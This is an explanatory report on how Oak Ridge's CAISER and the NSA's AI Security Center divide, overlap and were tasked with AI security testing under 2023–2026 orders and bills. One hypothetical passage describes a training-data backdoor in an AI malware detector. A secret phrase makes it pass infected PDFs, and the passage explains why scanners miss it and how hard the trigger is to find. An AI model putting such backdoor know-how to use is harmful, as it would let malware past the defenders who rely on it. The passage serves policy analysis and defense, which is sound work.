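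Section 704 would bring back the test-bed. According to the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), private and academic researchers could use it for AI security research, including testing models before release. ExecutiveGov reported that the House Intelligence Committee approved its own version of the annual intelligence bill in July 2026. The two chambers would have to agree on a text before either proposal could become law, and the test-bed has already dropped out of this process once.

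### Staff, money and secret work

Tahira Mammen appeared on the NSA's podcast in September 2024 as the center's chief. The center's staff size and budget are not public. Congress puts the amounts for intelligence activities in a classified schedule, which the law forbids the president from disclosing except in narrow circumstances. The government does publish the overall request for the National Intelligence Program, which was $81.9 billion for fiscal year 2027, but that figure covers many agencies and can't be used to estimate the center's size.

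Because of the secrecy, outsiders also can't see most of the evidence of whether the center works, such as how often it passes a useful warning to a company or whether its advice has ever stopped a theft. The Senate's proposed pilot doesn't answer the question either, since the NSA may already share intelligence with some developers under other arrangements. Following the public guides is voluntary, and the NSA has published no figures on how many contractors or agencies do so.

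## Where does their work divide, and where does it overlap?

The table compares the two centers on what their parents have made public.

| | CAISER | NSA's AI Security Center |
|---|---|---|
| Parent | Oak Ridge National Laboratory (Department of Energy) | National Security Agency (Defense Department) |
| Main customers | Federal agencies that want to use AI | Managers of national security systems, and defense contractors |
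| Main product | Experiments, test methods and software tools | Security guidance |
| Use of intelligence | Little visible; works mostly from published research | Central to its mission, but hard to see in its guidance |
| Openness | Publishes papers, restricts some results | Publishes guidance, keeps most other work secret |

### A contractor buys a poisoned detector

Suppose a company that makes fighter jet parts buys an AI detector to screen PDFs in its email. Someone has poisoned the detector's training data in the way Begoli described, so it lets infected files through if they contain a secret phrase.

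The NSA center's customers include defense contractors. If a contractor's security staff follow the center's published guidance, they will ask the detector's developer for a threat model and a list of data sources, and inspect the detector in a separate zone before connecting it to the main network. These checks might expose a careless vendor but probably not the back door, which code scanners, ordinary tests and digital signatures can all miss.

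Finding the back door is closer to CAISER's job, since its researchers test models by attacking them. But ORNL presents this testing as help for federal agencies, so the company would probably need a military customer to ask on its behalf.

The search would also be hard. If the phrase is three words long and the attacker chose from a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are a trillion possibilities. Trying them all would take about 1,900 years at the 60,000 prompts an hour that ORNL reports for Photon. That estimate is too high, because a small malware detector runs much faster than a language model, and a good search program would use the detector's scores to narrow the options. But the attacker could have picked a longer phrase, which would take longer to find.

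Suppose the NSA intercepts a message in which the hackers mention the phrase. A tester can add it to a thousand infected PDFs and count how many more get through than before, perhaps in an afternoon. The NSA could also warn the company through the Cybersecurity Collaboration Center. The Washington Times (2023) reported Nakasone as saying that the Collaboration Center and private analysts had stopped known Chinese government hackers from breaching part of the defense industrial base the year before.

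The warning alone would protect only this one company. CAISER could investigate whether other phrases also work, whether retraining removes the back door, and whether rival detectors have the same flaw. The NSA's center could then add the findings to its guidance. The two centers would be doing different stages of the same job, but only if the NSA was willing to share the phrase with Oak Ridge.

The center's guidance is voluntary, so the company could ignore it. The NSA would have more authority if the detector also ran on a classified network. MeriTalk reported that a presidential memorandum of 12 June 2026 strengthened the NSA director's role as national manager for such systems. That authority belongs to the director, not the AI Security Center.

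### Duplication, or two stages of one process?

Both centers test AI for weaknesses, according to their parent organizations. Nakasone said at the launch that the NSA's center would be the agency's main hub for scrutinizing and testing AI, and the NSA now advertises a "hacker mindset" on the center's page. ORNL offers assessments that cover the model as well as hardware, software, data supply chains and human processes.

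"Testing AI" can mean checking whether an attacker can make a system fail, or checking whether the system could help an attacker. A model can do badly on one test and well on the other. A face recognition model, for example, may be easy to fool but useless to a hacker. CAISER's published work is mostly about making systems fail. The tests that presidents have assigned to the NSA since 2024 are largely about what a model could help a hacker do.

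Jailbreaks fall under both centers' work, since they matter most when the model behind the safeguards is dangerous. Photon's jailbreak prompts could help the NSA, though the agency may well have built something similar. The NSA's center has published no test results, so outsiders can't tell whether it repeats Oak Ridge's experiments. Some repetition would be useful anyway, given Begoli's complaint that many published attacks only partly work.

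In cybersecurity, the two centers seem to work at successive stages. CAISER tests on its cyber range whether an AI defense catches malware, and the NSA's center advises the people who might install one. Their advice also overlaps little, since the NSA writes instructions for system administrators, while CAISER's outreach is for policymakers, the national security community and the general public.

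The two centers seem most likely to duplicate each other's work in industry partnerships, because both want to work with the same few AI developers. Sadovnik told the Defense Writers Group that he and his colleagues had been to "a bunch of different workshops" with companies to work out how to do red teaming. Begoli mentioned meeting a company that the transcript calls "Entropik", almost certainly Anthropic. The NSA's center also seeks to work with AI developers, as does CAISI, the model-testing center at NIST, so a developer's security team could end up explaining the same model to all three centers.

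### Is there any direct contact?

No joint project, paper or agreement between CAISER and the NSA's AI Security Center appears to be public. Nakasone named national labs as partners in 2023, and the NSA's page for its center still has an entry on how the labs can get involved. But ORNL doesn't mention the NSA on CAISER's main page or in its account of CAISER's summit.

The two centers have no documented working relationship, but this is only weak evidence that they don't cooperate, because joint work could be classified. It is still some evidence, because the NSA's center does announce some partnerships. For example, it openly released its October 2026 guidance on AI incidents with CAISI, NIST's AI center.

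Oak Ridge has military customers of its own. Vanderbilt University's *Tennessee institutions partner to develop dependable AI for national security applications* (2024) announced a project with the lab and cited CAISER as part of what Oak Ridge had built in the field. The partners planned to develop training, testing and evaluation methods to speed up the Defense Department's adoption of AI, according to *Vanderbilt, ORNL to partner on AI national security project*. The NSA is part of that department, so the two centers serve some of the same military users even if they have no contact with each other.

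### Who got the job of testing AI?

Presidents Biden and Trump have both assigned AI testing to federal agencies. Their documents often name the NSA or the Department of Energy without naming either center, so readers can easily mistake a parent agency's assignment for its center's.

Biden's executive order of October 2023 gave the Department of Energy testing work but named neither center. In Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *ORNL supports executive order for safe, secure and trustworthy AI*, Begoli described CAISER as one of the earliest organizations to study these problems scientifically, and the lab called its AI work a good match for the order. When a reporter asked about CAISER's role under the order, Begoli said it was supporting other agencies, mainly with red-teaming experiments. Trump rescinded the order in January 2025.

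Biden's National Security Memorandum 25, from October 2024, told the NSA to work through its AI Security Center to develop fast, classified tests of whether AI models could help with offensive cyber operations. It gave the Department of Energy the equivalent job for nuclear and radiological risks, without mentioning CAISER.

A month later, NIST's AI Safety Institute, which became CAISI in 2025, set up a task force called Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS). Its members were to develop evaluation methods and run red-teaming exercises together. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists the NSA among the first members, along with the Department of Energy and ten of its 17 national laboratories. NIST didn't name the ten, but it would be a little surprising if Oak Ridge, which has Frontier and an AI security center, were left out. If Oak Ridge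 is a member, TRAINS is the most likely place for staff from the two centers to have met. By May 2026 the task force had participants from more than 10 agencies.

CAISI was also making agreements with developers. Anthropic and OpenAI had already agreed to give NIST access to major new models before and after release. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported that the Commerce Department, NIST's parent, announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. At that point CAISI seemed to be the government's main contact for developers on AI testing.

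### The June 2026 order: NSA decides, NIST is consulted

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which gave the NSA's director the central decision. The process has three steps:

1. The Treasury, the NSA and the civilian cyber defense agency CISA lead the development of classified benchmarks, which measure how good AI models are at advanced cyber operations. They also set a threshold.
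2. The NSA's director decides whether a model is over the threshold, after consulting officials who include the National Cyber Director and the head of CISA. A model over the threshold is a "covered frontier model".
3. The developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The developer and the government choose those partners together.

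Trusted partners get the model first, so the 30 days may not be the last 30 before a public launch. The scheme is voluntary, and Trump wrote into the order that nobody should read this part as authorizing mandatory licensing or approval of new models.

NIST's director has only a consulting role in the process. The order does not mention CAISI, the Department of Energy, CAISER or the NSA's AI Security Center. The Energy Department could still join under a general clause about coordinating with other agencies, and the NSA's director could assign the technical work to the AI Security Center, but the order requires neither.

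A White House directive also limited CAISI that month, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which still described CAISI as the federal government's main AI testing unit.

Three days after the order, Trump issued the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which replaced Biden's 2024 memorandum. The new memorandum does name the AI Security Center. It directs the NSA, acting through the center and alongside the secretaries of energy and defense and the Director of National Intelligence, to develop partnerships with willing AI companies. The partnerships are meant to protect the most advanced American AI, including from malicious distillation, in which someone trains a copycat model on another model's outputs. They may include sharing threat intelligence, joint red teaming, vetting staff and joint research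 that companies can't do alone.

This is the closest that federal policy has come to giving both centers the same task. CAISER is an obvious candidate for the Energy Department's share of the red teaming and research, but Trump named only the energy secretary, who could choose another laboratory. The agencies had until early October 2026 to develop the partnerships. The memorandum also tells them to coordinate their dealings with companies "when practicable", evidently to keep several agencies from pestering the same developer.

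The memorandum also gives the NSA's director a leading part in writing standard methods for testing national security AI. CAISER develops test methods too, so the risk of duplication is more serious here than with the guidance documents. The centers' work fits together if the NSA

draws on Oak Ridge's methods for its standard, but some of that work is wasted if the NSA starts from scratch.

### A testing framework that nobody outside can read

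The order gave officials 60 days to design the voluntary framework. A White House official said they had finished on time, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The next day, Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only participating companies would get the details. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

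The public doesn't know which agency does the hands-on testing, or whether a national laboratory takes part. The NSA clearly wants a large role. *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported in August that the agency was taking a key part in the program, though the NSA's deputy director did not say which companies had joined.

Before the framework was finished, the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) pointed out that the order doesn't make clear which organizations should do technical work such as building the benchmarks, or with what resources.

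The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, objects to how much power the NSA's director has. In its *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu argues that the director both helps set the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside expert in a position to catch mistakes. Liu wants federally funded research centers to act as independent assessors, while agencies keep the final decision. This would add time and cost, but Liu considers that manageable because the centers she has in mind already have secure facilities and Defense Department contracts.

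Oak Ridge is a federally funded research center too, and CAISER's stated purpose is to provide objective analysis of AI's weaknesses. But Oak Ridge isn't among Liu's four examples, which include MITRE and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory. Her examples already work with the agencies running the benchmarks, while CAISER has no such public tie to the NSA.

### Is the NSA the only agency that can do this?

In *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, an Axios report of 6 December, VandeHei (2026) describes a much more forceful NSA than the voluntary order suggests. He reports that the agency examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and occasionally slows them down, "like a secret regulatory regime", and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several models.

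VandeHei wrote his story because Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had told the NSA and CAISI that they were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. The administration asked them to pause that work, and he couldn't establish whether all of them did. OpenAI and Anthropic have since confirmed publicly that their researchers found mathematical weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet, though they see no immediate threat.

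VandeHei also claims that the NSA is the only federal agency with the skill and staff to red-team top models and handle a sudden encryption crisis. He is probably right if he means both together, since codebreaking is the NSA's specialty, but the claim isn't true of red teaming alone.

CAISI is the clearest counterexample. CyberScoop reported that OpenAI and Anthropic gave CAISI and its British counterpart access to models, safety filters and training data so that government researchers could test them. The work later expanded to red-teaming OpenAI's AI agents. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes research that CAISI published with several frontier labs, using data from a large public contest to attack AI agents. In VandeHei's own story, the companies took their encryption news to CAISI as well as the NSA.

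The national laboratories are a weaker counterexample. Photon gives CAISER the means to attack large models in bulk, but ORNL hasn't named a frontier model it has tested. Another Energy Department laboratory, the National Laboratory of the Rockies, is still developing its red-teaming framework with Cornell Tech, according to its *Security of Artificial Intelligence*. The labs' strongest case is nuclear risk, because a tester needs to know how nuclear bombs work to judge whether a chatbot's advice would help somebody build one, and the Department of Energy has that expertise.

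The report of rejected models is harder to check, because VandeHei doesn't name the models or say how many there were. At least one intervention has separate support. The Congressional Research Service mentioned in July that the administration had required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced cyber abilities, though it did not attribute that decision to the NSA.

VandeHei writes about the NSA as a whole and never mentions the AI Security Center. The agency has tens of thousands of people working at its headquarters and was breaking codes long before it had an AI center. The center's staff may be among those testing the models, but its basic job is to protect AI systems from attack. The encryption problem is outside that job because it concerns what AI systems could do to everything else.
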